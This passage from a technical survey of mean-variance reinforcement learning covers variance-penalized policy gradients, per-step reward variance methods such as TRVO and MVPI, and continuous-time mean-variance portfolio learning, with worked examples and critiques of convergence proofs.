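Changing all parameters together requires only two simulations, however many parameters the policy has. Changes in the other parameters disturb each slope estimate, but these disturbances average out because the signs of the changes are random. For the robot at θ = 0 with β = 0.05 and d = 0.1, exact critics would give a slope of 0.04996, close to the true value of 0.05. Real critics are inexact, and dividing by d magnifies their errors. An error of 0.01 in Ĵ⁺ − Ĵ would change the slope estimate by about 0.16, roughly three times the true slope. Prashanth and Fu add that this approach treats the MDP as a black box and ignores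 its structure.

Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh also give a version that draws the perturbations from a normal distribution, and second-order versions that estimate the curvature of the objective. In their experiments, the second-order versions were generally more accurate, but they require inverting a matrix at every step.

In the convergence proof, the critics learn fastest, the policy more slowly, and β slowest. The algorithm converges near a local saddle point, where no small change in the policy improves the penalized objective and β no longer changes. This result applies to the objective as the critics estimate it, and Tamar and Mannor object that the error from the critics' features may be large.

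A saddle point may also fail to exist, as happens for the robot when the variance limit is 8.25. For any fixed β, its penalized score curves upward in p, so the peaks are at the two ends. While the robot takes the aisle, its variance is over the limit and β rises. Once β passes about 0.067, the robot switches to the corridor. β then falls, and the robot switches back when β is below about 0.059. The squared penalty of Tamar and colleagues does not produce this cycle.

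Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh tested their algorithms on simulated traffic signals. They aimed to shorten delays by keeping the number of vehicles in the road network low, and to make delays more predictable. The risk-sensitive algorithms had a higher long-run cost but a lower variance than versions that optimized only the mean.

### Updating the target along with the policy

The target reformulation removes the product J∇J altogether. For a fixed target, the agent maximizes an ordinary expectation, so one episode gives an unbiased gradient. Liu and colleagues treat the target itself, τ = y + 1/(2β), as the extra number and maximize

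2τ(J + 1/(2β)) − τ² − M

over both τ and θ. After each episode, the agent updates them in turn, which is called block coordinate ascent:

τ ← τ + α(2G + 1/β − 2τ)

θ ← θ + η(2τG − G²)z.

This looks quite different from the method of running estimates, but the two are nearly the same. The first update makes τ − 1/(2β) a running average of the returns, which is what Ĵ was. Replacing τ with Ĵ + 1/(2β) in the second gives

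2τG − G² = (1/β)[G − β(G² − 2ĴG)].

This is the policy update of Tamar and colleagues with a constant β, apart from the factor 1/β. Liu and colleagues add a proof that the step sizes for the policy and the running average can be of the same order, so the policy need not change ever more slowly than the average.

They also prove that if both step sizes are constants of order 1/√N, the expected squared length of the gradient, at an episode chosen at random from the first N, is at most of order 1/√N. The proof assumes a smooth objective with bounded gradients and bounded noise. Because the agent updates τ and then θ from the same episode, a small bias remains, proportional to the step size.

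Liu and colleagues tested the algorithm on the portfolio problem, on deciding when to exercise a financial option, and on deciding when to accept a changing price. They tuned β separately for each algorithm. The table gives the mean return, with the standard deviation in brackets:

| Algorithm | Portfolio | Option | Accepting a price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block coordinate ascent | 29.75 (0.33) | 0.248 (0.0048) | −1.48 (0.0046) |
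| Policy gradient on the mean alone | 29.17 (1.18) | 0.248 (0.0092) | −1.48 (0.0075) |
| Method of Tamar and colleagues | 28.58 (0.86) | 0.224 (0.0069) | −2.86 (0.0042) |

Block coordinate ascent did well on all three tasks. In the portfolio problem, its standard deviation was 72% lower than that of the policy gradient that maximizes only the mean. But its mean was also higher, which suggests that the policy gradient had not finished learning. Since the update rules are so similar, the gap between block coordinate ascent and the older method probably comes from the step sizes, the form of the penalty and the tuning. The gap is evidence that the newer method is easier to train, not that its objective is better.

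### A direct variance critic

The method in *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, by Jain, Patil and colleagues, uses the direct estimator of Sherstan and colleagues as its variance critic. The agent can update its policy after every step:

θ ← θ + η zₜ [γᵗ Ĵ(sₜ, aₜ) − βγ²ᵗ σ̂²(sₜ, aₜ)].

Here σ̂²(s, a) is the estimated variance of the return after taking action a in state s. The value critic learns fastest, then the variance critic, then the policy.

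This update is simple, but the gradient formula behind it omits a term. One way the later policy affects the variance of the return from the start is by changing the squared prediction errors of earlier steps, and the proof wrongly sets this effect to zero. Suppose the agent takes one forced step, then chooses a guaranteed reward of 4 with probability p and a guaranteed reward of 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the variance is 16p(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to p is 16(1 − 2p), which equals 8 at p = 0.25. The formula gives 0 for every p, because neither reward is uncertain once the agent has chosen it.

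As a result, each choice accounts only for the variance that comes after it. Without discounting, the equilibrium agent of the earlier section does the same. In the two-stage example with β = 3, suppose the state records the result of the gamble and the agent starts by taking the second reward half the time. The true gradient moves the agent toward declining that reward after a win, which leads to the committed plan with a score of 1. The formula always moves it toward taking the reward, which leads to a score of 0.75. Jain and colleagues prove convergence to a locally optimal policy for tasks with a table entry per state, but their proof relies on this formula, so it does not establish a local optimum of E[G] − β Var[G].

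Jain and colleagues designed their grid experiments so that the variance comes from noisy places the agent can avoid, and the update should still work in this case. In one experiment, an agent crosses four connected rooms to reach a goal worth 50. One patch of the floor gives random rewards with mean 0 and standard deviation 8. The variance-penalized agent learned to avoid the patch by taking another hallway. Over 100 runs, it had a similar mean return to an agent that maximized only the mean, and a much lower variance. A very large β reduced exploration and worsened performance.

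They also added the penalty to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and tested it on three simulated robots that learn to run or hop. The last column gives the reduction in variance that would result from simply scaling every PPO return down to the new mean:

| Task | PPO mean | Penalized mean | Reduction in variance | Reduction from scaling alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
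| HalfCheetah | 1557 | 1373 | 93% | 22% |
| Hopper | 1944 | 1624 | 39% | 30% |
| Walker2d | 3058 | 2625 | 24% | 26% |

The penalty made HalfCheetah's returns much less variable but lowered their mean by 12%. For Walker2d, the reduction in variance was no larger than would be expected if the return on every run were 14% lower. An implementation of Tamar and Mannor's method within PPO kept the mean return within about 2% of PPO's on all three tasks, but it reduced the variance substantially only for HalfCheetah, by 50%.

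The off-policy version learns about one policy, π, from the actions of another, b. It corrects for this by multiplying later returns by the ratio ρ = π(a|s)/b(a|s). This keeps the mean correct, but the variance recursion contains ρ² and gives the variance of the reweighted returns. Suppose π always chooses an action that gives a reward of 10, and b chooses it half the time. The reweighted return is 20 or 0 with equal probability, so its variance is 100, although the return under π is always 10. The penalty therefore depends partly on how the agent gathered its data. The algorithm nonetheless learned to go around a noisy puddle in a grid when the behavior policy moved randomly, and it had a lower variance than the methods it was compared with.

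### Squared returns and noisy gradients

All these methods must handle large squared numbers. If the robot's bonus for arriving rises by 100, neither the variance of its return nor the gradient of that variance changes. However, when the gradient is estimated with (G² − 2JG)z, the four trips in the first example now contribute 5565, 5565, −5555 and −5559. They still average 4, but one extra corridor trip would raise the average to more than 1100.

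Because z averages zero, the agent can add J²z to each term without changing the expected gradient. This gives

∇Var[G] = E[(G − J)²z].

The four contributions are then −0.125, −0.125, 10.125 and 6.125, whatever the size of the bonus. An agent that works with estimates can use Ĵ in place of J.

Centering the returns does not remove the dependence on reward scale, so rescaling the rewards still requires a new β and a new step size. In the PPO results for Walker2d, the returns have a mean of about 3,000 and a variance of about 1.2 million. A β of 0.001 gives a penalty of about 1,200, and a β of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 12,000, four times the mean.

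Rare outcomes are also a problem because the noise in the estimate depends on the fourth power of the returns. If the robot had an accident in the aisle and finished with a return of −95, that trip would contribute about 5,050 to the centered estimate, 500 times as much as a trip down a clear aisle.

### What the algorithms converge to

| Method | Objective | Experience per update | Proven result |
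| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tamar and colleagues | Variance limit with squared penalty, or Sharpe ratio | One episode | Gradient goes to zero |
| Tamar and Mannor | E[G] − β Var[G] | One episode | Gradient goes to zero, with compatible features |
| Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh | Variance limit with adaptive β, discounted | Two simulated runs | Converges near a local saddle point of the estimated objective |
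| Liu and colleagues | E[G] − β Var[G] | One episode | Gradient goes to zero, with a bound for finite experience |
| Jain and colleagues | E[G] − β Var[G], discounted | One step | Local optimum claimed, but the gradient formula omits a term |

None of these results guarantees the best policy, because a zero gradient means only that the policy is at a stationary point, which is usually a local optimum. The robot can get stuck at a worse local optimum even with a single parameter. With β = 0.06, the aisle scores 5.04 and the corridor 5, and the score is lowest at p = 1/6, where p is the probability of taking the aisle. If the robot starts with p below 1/6, it will follow the exact gradient to the corridor.

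A poor policy can also have a small gradient, so a bound on the gradient's size cannot distinguish it from a good one. With β = 0.05, the slope is positive for every p, so the robot should always move toward the aisle. But at p = 0.01, the gradient with respect to θ is only about 0.0015, because p barely changes with θ when it is so close to zero.

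## Variance of single rewards instead of the whole return

Nearly all the methods so far try to keep the total reward from a run close to its average. Another family penalizes the spread of the individual rewards within a run. This makes planning much easier but changes what the agent avoids, and researchers disagree about whether the new target is sensible.

### The variance of a randomly drawn reward

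Let R be the reward at a step drawn at random from the steps an agent takes under one policy. In an endless task without discounting, every step is equally likely to be drawn. With discounting, step t has probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, so earlier steps count for more. The per-step reward variance is

Var[R] = E[(R − E[R])²],

and the agent maximizes E[R] − β Var[R]. In the discounted case E[R] = (1 − γ)E[G], so the two kinds of objective agree when β = 0.

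Suppose the warehouse robot starts a new trip as soon as it finishes the last one. Seven minutes in the corridor then bring six rewards of −1 and one of 11. The last row of the table describes an aisle that the forklift never blocks:

| Route | Average reward per minute | Per-step variance | Return variance of one trip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor | 0.71 | 17.6 | 0 |
| Aisle, blocked half the time | 1 | 20 | 16 |
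| Aisle, always clear | 5 | 36 | 0 |

Removing the forklift makes every trip equally fast, but it raises the per-step variance from 20 to 36 because rewards of −1 and 11 become equally common. When β is above 0.25, the blocked aisle scores higher than the clear one under the per-step objective.

### A quadratic program

In *Variance-Penalized Markov Decision Processes*, Filar, Kallenberg and Lee (1989) added a penalty for variability in the stream of rewards to both the long-run average reward and the discounted return. They wrote the problem in terms of state-action frequencies x(s, a). In the long-run case, x(s, a) is the fraction of steps on which the agent is in state s and takes action a. The constraints are again linear and now require the agent to leave each state as often as it enters.

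The mean reward is Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) and the mean squared reward is Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)², so the objective is

Σ x(s, a)[r(s, a) − βr(s, a)²] + β(Σ x(s, a) r(s, a))².

The last term is the square of a linear expression, which makes this a quadratic program. It needs only one variable for each state-action pair. The linear programs for the whole return also had to track accumulated reward, which could turn 100 states into 100,000.

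The squared term has a plus sign, so the objective is convex. Its maximum is therefore at a corner of the set of possible frequencies, which corresponds to a deterministic policy, but other corners can be local maxima. Suppose an agent chooses at every step between guaranteed rewards of 0 and 4. If it takes the 4 a fraction p of the time, the mean is 4p and the variance is 16p(1 − p). With β = 1 the score is 16p² − 12p, which is 0 at p = 0, falls to −2.25 at p = 0.375 and rises to 4 at p = 1. An agent that always takes the 0 would lower its score by occasionally taking the 4, even though always taking the 4 is best.

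Huang and Kallenberg (1994), in *On Finding Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Chains*, gave a way to find the best corner. They replace the squared term with a fixed weight θ on the mean, which leaves the linear program

maximize Σ x(s, a)[r(s, a) − βr(s, a)² + θr(s, a)].

For each θ, this is an ordinary MDP with a changed reward. The identity behind the target reformulation shows that the best policy for the penalized objective also solves this problem when θ = 2βy, where y is that policy's mean reward. Because y is unknown in advance, the method uses parametric linear programming to follow the solution as θ increases. The solution changes at only finitely many values of θ. The method evaluates each policy found this way on the original objective and keeps the best.

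In the example, the changed reward for taking the 4 is 4θ − 12, so the solution switches from 0 to 4 at θ = 3. The planner then compares the true scores of the two policies, 0 and 4, and picks the better one. Huang and Kallenberg's method can also maximize the ratio of mean to standard deviation, or minimize variance with a bound on the mean.

Sobel's *Mean-Variance Tradeoffs in an Undiscounted MDP* (1994) computes efficient combinations of mean and variance with a linear program that has one more constraint than the program for average reward. This works if every policy eventually settles into a single recurring group of states.

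The construction of Mannor and Tsitsiklis shows that planning for the whole return is NP-hard even for one fixed value of y. With per-step variance, a planner can solve the problem quickly for each y, so it can try a grid of values. If the grid spacing is h, the best policy it finds scores at most βh²/4 below the optimum. For rewards between −1 and 20, a spacing of 0.5 requires solving 43 ordinary MDPs, and with β = 0.1 the loss is at most about 0.006.

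### Policy iteration for long-run variance

Xia (2020), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Combined Metrics of Mean and Variance*, developed a version of policy iteration for the long-run problem. Suppose the current policy has mean reward y. The agent computes the value of each action using the reward

r(s, a) − β(r(s, a) − y)²,

with y held fixed, and switches to better actions wherever it can. Xia proves that the change in the true score is the improvement measured with y fixed, averaged over the states the new policy visits, plus β(y′ − y)², where y′ is the new mean. The squared term is never negative, so the switch cannot lower the true score.

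However, the procedure leaves out that squared term when it chooses actions, so it can miss improvements. In the example with rewards of 0 and 4, an agent that starts by always taking 0 has y = 0 and values the other action at 4 − 4² = −12, so it never switches. Including the squared term would add 16, so switching would actually gain 4. In general, Xia proves convergence only to a local optimum.

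If every policy has the same mean, the squared term is always zero and the procedure finds the global optimum. Xia's application is a battery that smooths the output of a wind farm, because fluctuations reduce power quality and threaten the stability of the grid. This application can come close to the equal-mean case, since a battery system that loses no energy and discards no wind power changes when the grid receives power but not how much it receives on average.

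Policy iteration for the whole return needs a stronger restriction. *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Xia, 2017) minimizes the variance of the discounted return among policies that have a prescribed mean return from every state. Fixing the means restores monotonicity, as it does when variance only breaks ties between policies with the highest mean. Here the prescribed means need not be the highest possible, but the user has to specify one for every state.

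Gosavi (2014) extended the per-step approach to learning in *Variance-penalized Markov Decision Processes*. The paper proposed a Bellman equation for controlling the variance of revenues, along with dynamic programming and reinforcement learning algorithms. Gosavi tested them on a small MDP and on scheduling preventive maintenance.

The long-run variance is also ambiguous when a run can get stuck in one part of the environment. *Variability Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1992) introduces two definitions that generally differ. Suppose a coin flip at the start determines whether the agent earns 0 or 10 at every later step. The variance is 0 around each run's own average, but 25 around the average over all runs, which is 5. Xia's analysis avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can always get from any state to any other, so every run has the same long-run average.

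### A bound on the return variance

Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, brought per-step variance into modern reinforcement learning under the name "reward volatility". They describe their analysis as the first of its kind, although Filar and colleagues had penalized the variability of the reward stream thirty years earlier. Their paper adds a useful link to the variance of the whole return:

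Var[G] ≤ Var[R]/(1 − γ)².

To prove it, let Dₜ = Rₜ − E[R] be the deviation of the reward at step t from the per-step mean. Since E[G] = E[R]/(1 − γ),

(1 − γ)(G − E[G]) = (1 − γ)(D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + …).

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the deviations, because the weights (1 − γ)γᵗ add up to 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the squares:

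(1 − γ)²(G − E[G])² ≤ (1 − γ)(D₀² + γD₁² + γ²D₂² + …).

Taking expectations gives (1 − γ)² Var[G] on the left and Var[R] on the right, which proves the bound.

The bound can be exact or very loose, depending on how rewards at different steps relate to each other. These are three cases with γ = 0.9:

| Rewards | Var[R] | Var[G] | Bound on Var[G] |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One coin flip fixes every reward at 0 or 10 | 25 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
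| A new coin flip at each step gives 0 or 10 | 25 | 132 | 2,500 |
| Lose 10, then gain 11.1, repeatedly | 111 | 0 | 11,111 |

The first two cases have the same per-step variance, but the return variance is 19 times larger in the first because good and bad rewards persist, and per-step variance doesn't measure these correlations. An agent that minimizes per-step variance will keep the return variance low if it can make the per-step variance very small. Otherwise, it may choose a policy with a higher return variance than necessary.

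The bound also affects how to read β. It implies that

E[R] − β Var[R] ≤ (1 − γ)(E[G] − β(1 − γ) Var[G]).

A high per-step score with risk coefficient β therefore guarantees a high score for the whole return, but only with the smaller risk coefficient β(1 − γ). For example, if γ = 0.99 and β = 1, the coefficient for the whole return is only 0.01.

### A linear Bellman equation and TRVO

For a fixed policy, let X(s, a) be the expected discounted sum of squared deviations from E[R] after action a in state s. Bisi and colleagues show that

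X(s, a) = (r(s, a) − E[R])² + γE[X(S′, A′)],

where A′ is the next action. This is an ordinary linear Bellman equation whose reward is the squared deviation. Sobel's recursion instead has a spread term that depends on the mean returns of the next states.

The value E[R] still depends on the policy, so a change in the policy also changes the reward in this equation. To first order this has no effect. The derivative of (R − c)² with respect to c is −2(R − c), which averages zero when c = E[R]. The gradient of the per-step variance is therefore

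∇Var[R] = E[X(s, a) ∇ log π(a|s)],

where the expectation is over the same random draw of steps that defines R.

An unbiased estimate of X needs three independent batches of experience, two for separate estimates of the mean and one for the rewards. Bisi and colleagues use a single batch instead. The resulting bias equals the variance of the estimated mean, which shrinks as the batch grows. If the estimated mean has a standard error of 0.1, the bias is 0.01.

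Their first algorithm, VOLA-PG, follows this gradient. Their second, Trust Region Volatility Optimization (TRVO), also limits how far the policy can move in one update. It adapts TRPO, a standard algorithm that limits updates in the same way but maximizes the mean return. TRVO limits each update because the agent has data only from its old policy, and a new policy may visit different states.

TRVO first estimates how much a new policy would improve the penalized score if it visited the same states as the old one. It then subtracts a term proportional to the largest change in the action probabilities at any state, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is a lower bound on the new policy's true score. The derivation drops the same nonnegative squared term that appears in Xia's formula. If the agent maximizes this bound exactly, no update can lower its score. The practical version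 uses TRPO's approximations, which do not preserve this guarantee.

Even the exact version would not ensure a good final policy. In the example with rewards of 0 and 4, an agent that initially chooses the reward of 4 less than 37.5% of the time improves its score by choosing it less and less often.

Bisi and colleagues first tested their algorithms on Tamar and colleagues' portfolio problem, changing the reward to the gain or loss in liquid assets at each step. VOLA-PG reached almost the same trade-off between mean and return variance as Tamar and colleagues' method, which penalizes return variance directly, and it achieved lower per-step variance. Using the easier target, per-step variance, sacrificed little here, but the loose cases in the table show that a similarly small loss is not guaranteed on other problems.

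The second test used daily prices of the S&P 500 stock index from the 1980s to 2019. On each day of a 50-day episode, the agent could buy, sell short or stay out of the market, and it paid a fee for changing its position. It observed the last ten daily price changes, its previous position and the time left in the episode. The comparison method, TRPO-exp, ran TRPO on rewards transformed by an exponential utility, (1 − e^(−cR))/c, where c sets the aversion to risk.

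TRVO achieved better combinations of mean return and per-step variance than TRPO-exp, which became unstable when c was large. VOLA-PG did worse than both within the same number of iterations because it had not converged. These results show that TRVO optimizes its objective well, but they provide little evidence about trading profits, since Bisi and colleagues left testing on data outside the training distribution to future work.

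### Mean-variance policy iteration

TRVO needs its own theory because its reward depends on the policy. Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2020), in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, remove this dependence by applying the target reformulation to single rewards. Their method, MVPI, alternates between two steps:

1. Set y to the average reward of the current policy.
2. Hold y fixed and train the policy on the changed reward r̂ = r − βr² + 2βyr.

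The second step is ordinary reinforcement learning, so the user can run any standard algorithm on the changed rewards. Xia and Yu's method alternates in the same way for the whole return, but the agent also has to track its accumulated reward.

As in Xia and Yu's procedure, no step can lower the true score. Training does not have to finish before the next update of y, as long as it improves the policy for the current y. TRVO is a special case in which the agent makes one trust-region update before each update of y. Its reward, r − β(r − y)², differs from r̂ only by the constant βy².

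Zhang and colleagues combined MVPI with TD3, an algorithm that learns a deterministic policy and can reuse experience from older policies. On simulated robots in MuJoCo, the combination outperformed plain TD3 and many earlier risk-averse methods on a risk-aware measure of performance. The researchers attribute much of the gain to deterministic policies and the reuse of experience, both of which earlier risk-averse methods lacked. The comparison is therefore good evidence that being able to choose a strong standard algorithm helps, but weaker evidence that per-step variance is a better target. The tasks also suit the method, since a robot that runs steadily earns similar rewards at every step.

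### When the timing of rewards matters

Bisi and colleagues use a small deterministic MDP to argue for per-step variance. An agent can repeat a cycle in which it loses 10 and then gains 10/γ, or one in which it loses 1 and then gains 1/γ. After discounting, each gain cancels the loss before it, so both cycles have a return of 0 with no variance. Their per-step variances are 100/γ and 1/γ. If the cycle with larger rewards also gave a tiny bonus, a mean-variance agent would choose it whatever the value of β.

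A trader might reasonably prefer the smaller cycle. Banks monitor the risk of their positions every day, and a firm may close a trader's position after a large loss, before it recovers. The return variance would reflect this possibility if the model included it, but a designer may not know how the firm would react. Penalizing daily swings is a simple substitute for modeling that reaction.

Luo and colleagues, who propose another measure of spread, use a maze example to argue against per-step variance. An agent has to reach a goal, and each step gives a reward of −1. The short route crosses a square with a random reward whose mean is also −1, while the longer route has no randomness. An agent that wants a predictable return should take the longer route, regardless of the reward for reaching the goal.

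Raising the goal reward from 10 to 20 leaves the return variance of the longer route at zero but raises its per-step variance from 10 to about 36.4. These figures fit a route with ten rewards of −1 followed by the goal reward. The per-step variance is then the squared gap between the two rewards times (1/11)(10/11), and the gap grows from 11 to 21.

This can make the agent give up on the goal. Suppose it starts again each time it reaches the goal, and compare the longer route with wandering forever:

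| Policy | Mean reward | Per-step variance | Score with β = 0.08 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a goal worth 10 | 0 | 10 | −0.8 |
| Reach a goal worth 20 | 0.91 | 36.4 | −2.0 |
| Wander forever | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The agent seeks the goal when the reward for reaching it is 10 but avoids it when the reward is 20. The objective causes this behavior, so a better training algorithm would not fix it.

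The changed reward in MVPI shows how the problem appears during learning. With β = 0.1, the goal reward of 20 becomes

20 − 0.1 × 20² + 2 × 0.1 × 20y = −20 + 4y.

For an agent that already takes the longer route, y is about 0.9 and the changed goal reward is about −16. The changed reward for an ordinary step is about −1.3, so reaching the goal looks much worse than taking another step. The problem is greater early in training, because an agent that only wanders has y = −1 and the changed goal reward is −24.

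An agent may still go to a goal with a negative reward, because reaching it may also end the episode and avoid the negative rewards of further steps. With y = 0.9 and γ = 0.9, wandering forever gives a return of about −13, which is higher than the −16 for reaching the goal. With γ = 0.99, wandering forever gives about −130, so the agent should still go to the goal. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the changed reward prevented the agent from reaching the goal.

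In both the trading cycle and the maze, the rewards are certain but differ from step to step, so the return variance is zero and the per-step variance is positive. The two differ in whether the timing of the rewards matters. In the maze, the large reward at the end is a bookkeeping choice. The designer could have spread the same total evenly over the eleven steps of the longer route, which would make its per-step variance zero without changing its return. In the trading cycle, the timing matters because the trader really does lose money on Monday, even if they regain it on Tuesday.

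Per-step variance therefore suits tasks in which each step matters on its own, such as daily trading, supplying wind power to the grid, or running a production line that finishes one item per step. Return variance is better for a parcel delivery, a fund judged on its annual performance, or any task with a large reward at the end. It is also the safer choice when good or bad conditions persist and the user cares about the total, because per-step variance is the same whether bad days come in a row or are scattered over the year. If someone reviews the results every week, the designer can treat each week's total as a single reward and penalize the variance of those totals.

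## Learning mean-variance investment in continuous time

When a fund is judged on its final value, the variance that matters is that of the whole return, which is hard to plan for in a general MDP. Investment is an exception because, if the investor can trade continuously and prices never jump, an exact formula gives the best plan to commit to at the start. A family of learning algorithms builds on this formula.

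### The investor's problem

*Continuous-Time Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* (Wang and Zhou, 2019) began this line of work with one risky asset and a riskless account. An investor starts with wealth x₀ and trades until time T. The investor wants the plan that minimizes the variance of final wealth among all plans with a mean final wealth of z. Wealth is discounted, so money in the riskless account keeps a constant value. The investor can borrow and sell short without limit.

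The asset's price follows a diffusion, which is a process that moves randomly but continuously, without jumps. Over a short time h, an investor who holds an amount u of the asset gains

u(μ − r)h + uσ√h ε,

where ε is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. The drift μ is the asset's average return per year, the volatility σ is the standard deviation of its yearly return, and r is the interest rate.

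The investor knows neither the drift μ nor the volatility σ. Volatility is fairly easy to estimate from prices observed many times a day. The drift is much harder, because its standard error after n years of data is σ/√n, however often the investor looks at the price. With a volatility of 20%, it takes 16 years to bring that error down to 5 percentage points. The best positions are also very sensitive to errors in μ, which is why Wang and Zhou turned to reinforcement learning.

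### Aiming at a wealth target

A Lagrange multiplier again removes the constraint on the mean. The investor minimizes

E[(x_T − w)²] − (w − z)²,

where x_T is final wealth and the multiplier w is now a level of wealth, not the accumulated reward. For a fixed w the second term is constant, so the investor simply tries to finish as close to w as possible. This is the target reformulation in another form, with w = z + 1/(2β), and it produces a committed plan.

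If the investor knew μ and σ, the best position at wealth x would be

u = (μ − r)/σ² × (w − x).

This is the earlier formula for trading over several periods, with the periods made very short. Let k be the square of the asset's Sharpe ratio, (μ − r)²/σ². Under this rule the average gap between wealth and the target shrinks at rate k, so mean final wealth is w − (w − x₀)e^(−kT). Setting this equal to z gives

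w = (z e^(kT) − x₀)/(e^(kT) − 1).

One market that Wang and Zhou simulate has μ = 30%, σ = 20% and r = 2%. The investor starts with wealth of 1 and wants mean wealth of 1.4 after one year. The Sharpe ratio is 1.4, so k = 1.4² = 1.96 and w is about 1.466. The first position is 7 × 0.466 = 3.26, so the investor borrows 2.26. The position falls to 1.16 if wealth rises to 1.3, and grows to 4.66 if wealth drops to 0.8. The variance of final wealth is (z − x₀)²/(e^(kT) − 1), or about 0.026.

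### Why this problem has a formula

Finding the best policy for a fixed target is NP-hard in a general MDP. It is easier in the investment problem, partly because the change in wealth is linear in the position and the investor can choose any position. In the Subset Sum MDP, by contrast, the agent has to add or subtract each number in full.

The cost is also quadratic. If the expected cost at some time is a multiple of (w − x)², then just before that time the best position is proportional to w − x and the expected cost is again a multiple of (w − x)². Working backward, the planner only has to track the coefficient, which is e^(−k(T−t)) at time t. In a general MDP, the planner has to track a separate value for every total the agent might have accumulated.

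Continuous trading simplifies the answer further, because over very short periods only the drift and volatility of the price matter. Li and Ng solved the problem without it, though, in discrete time, and *Discrete-Time Mean-Variance Strategy Based on Reinforcement Learning* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2023) derives a discrete-time version of Wang and Zhou's method that allows more general distributions of returns.

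### Randomized positions and the entropy bonus

A reinforcement learning agent usually has to try different actions to find out how good they are. Wang and Zhou therefore let the investor choose a probability distribution over positions and draw from it at every moment. To encourage variety, they reward the distribution's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is. For a normal distribution, doubling the standard deviation raises the entropy by ln 2, or about 0.69. For a given w, the investor now minimizes

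E[(x_T − w)²] − λ × (entropy added up over time),

where the exploration weight λ sets the size of the bonus.

Wang and Zhou prove that the best distribution is normal (Gaussian), with

mean (μ − r)/σ² × (w − x) and variance λ/(2σ²) × e^(k(T−t)).

The normal distribution appears because the expected cost at each moment is a quadratic function of the position. With an entropy bonus, the best probability density is proportional to e^(−cost/λ), which is a normal density when the cost is quadratic.

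The mean is the position that an investor without the bonus would take. Wealth affects only the mean, and λ affects only the variance. In the example with λ = 0.01, the standard deviation of the position falls from 0.94 at the start of the year to 0.35 at the end. Wang and Zhou explain that exploration matters less as the investor learns, but the formula takes k as given, so it includes no learning. A better explanation is that the investor has time to correct the effects of early noise.

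Exploration leaves the mean of final wealth unchanged and adds λT/2 to its variance. In the example, the variance rises from 0.026 to 0.031.

### Policy improvement and the EMV algorithm

The formula still contains the unknown μ and σ, so the investor has to learn the policy. Wang and Zhou first prove a policy improvement theorem. If a policy's expected cost curves upward as a function of wealth, the slope and curvature of that cost define a Gaussian policy that is at least as good.

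If the first policy is Gaussian with a mean proportional to w − x, and its variance changes exponentially with time, two policy improvements reach the optimum. The expected cost of such a policy is a multiple of (w − x)² plus a term that depends only on time, so the ratio of the cost's slope to its curvature in x does not depend on the initial policy. The first improvement therefore gives the right mean, and the second gives the right variance.

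This calculation assumes exact costs and a known market. The practical algorithm, EMV (for "exploratory mean-variance"), approximates it from experience:

1. Trade for one simulated year, drawing a position from the current policy each day.
2. Compare the estimated costs on successive days, and adjust the parameters to reduce the squared temporal-difference errors.
3. After every ten years, change the target by w ← w − α(average final wealth − z).

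If α = 0.05, the average final wealth is 1.5 and the required mean is 1.4, w would fall by 0.005. Positions then shrink, which lowers the mean. EMV needs only a few parameters because it uses the known shapes of the cost function and the policy instead of neural networks.

### Simulations against two baselines

Wang and Zhou tested EMV in 28 markets, with drifts from −50% to 50% and volatilities from 10% to 40%. They trained it for 20,000 one-year episodes in each market and measured results over the last 2,000. The adaptive-control baseline estimates μ and σ by maximum likelihood from the latest 100 daily prices and plugs them into the exact formula. The other baseline, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), trains two neural networks.

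EMV had a higher Sharpe ratio than maximum likelihood in all 28 markets and than DDPG in 23. It trained in under ten seconds, while DDPG took about three hours. The table gives the Sharpe ratios for five of the markets. Its last two columns come from the formulas above, which give √k for holding a constant amount of the asset for a year and √(e^k − 1) for the best committed plan.

| Drift, volatility | EMV | Maximum likelihood | DDPG | Constant position | Best committed plan |
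| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10%, 20% | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 30%, 20% | 1.39 | 0.12 | 1.61 | 1.40 | 2.47 |
| 50%, 20% | 2.35 | 0.21 | 6.50 | 2.40 | 17.8 |
| 30%, 40% | 0.72 | 0.02 | −0.66 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 50%, 40% | 1.17 | −0.01 | −1.11 | 1.20 | 1.79 |

EMV was much more reliable than DDPG, but it does not seem to have found the best plan. In all 28 markets, its Sharpe ratio was within 0.17 of the ratio for a constant position. A learned position that responded too weakly to wealth would produce this result. The updates would raise w until the mean reached its target, and with w so far from wealth, the position would hardly change during the year.

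The comparison with maximum likelihood is also uneven. The baseline estimates the drift from 100 days of prices, which at a volatility of 20% gives a standard error of about 32 percentage points. EMV learned from 20,000 years of prices in each market, enough to reduce that error to 0.14 points. The short window helps the baseline follow a changing market, but EMV was still the most stable of the three methods when Wang and Zhou tested them with slowly changing drift and volatility.

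### Wealth approaches the target from below

Without exploration noise, an investor who starts below the target never reaches it. Let D = w − x be the gap. The position is proportional to D, so every gain or loss is also proportional to D, and the gap at the end is

D_T = D₀ exp(−1.5kT − √(kT) ε).

An exponential is always positive, so wealth stays below w however well the asset does. As wealth approaches the target, the investor sells, and the position shrinks toward zero. In the example, half of all runs end above 1.44, but none reaches 1.466.

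Losses have no such limit. The investor in the example has about a 3% chance of losing all the initial wealth at some point in the year. Under the formula, the investor then borrows more and takes an even larger position.

Exploration noise lets wealth cross the target w. When wealth x equals w, the average position is zero but individual draws are nonzero, so a price change can push wealth above w. The average position then becomes negative, as in the plan for separate periods.

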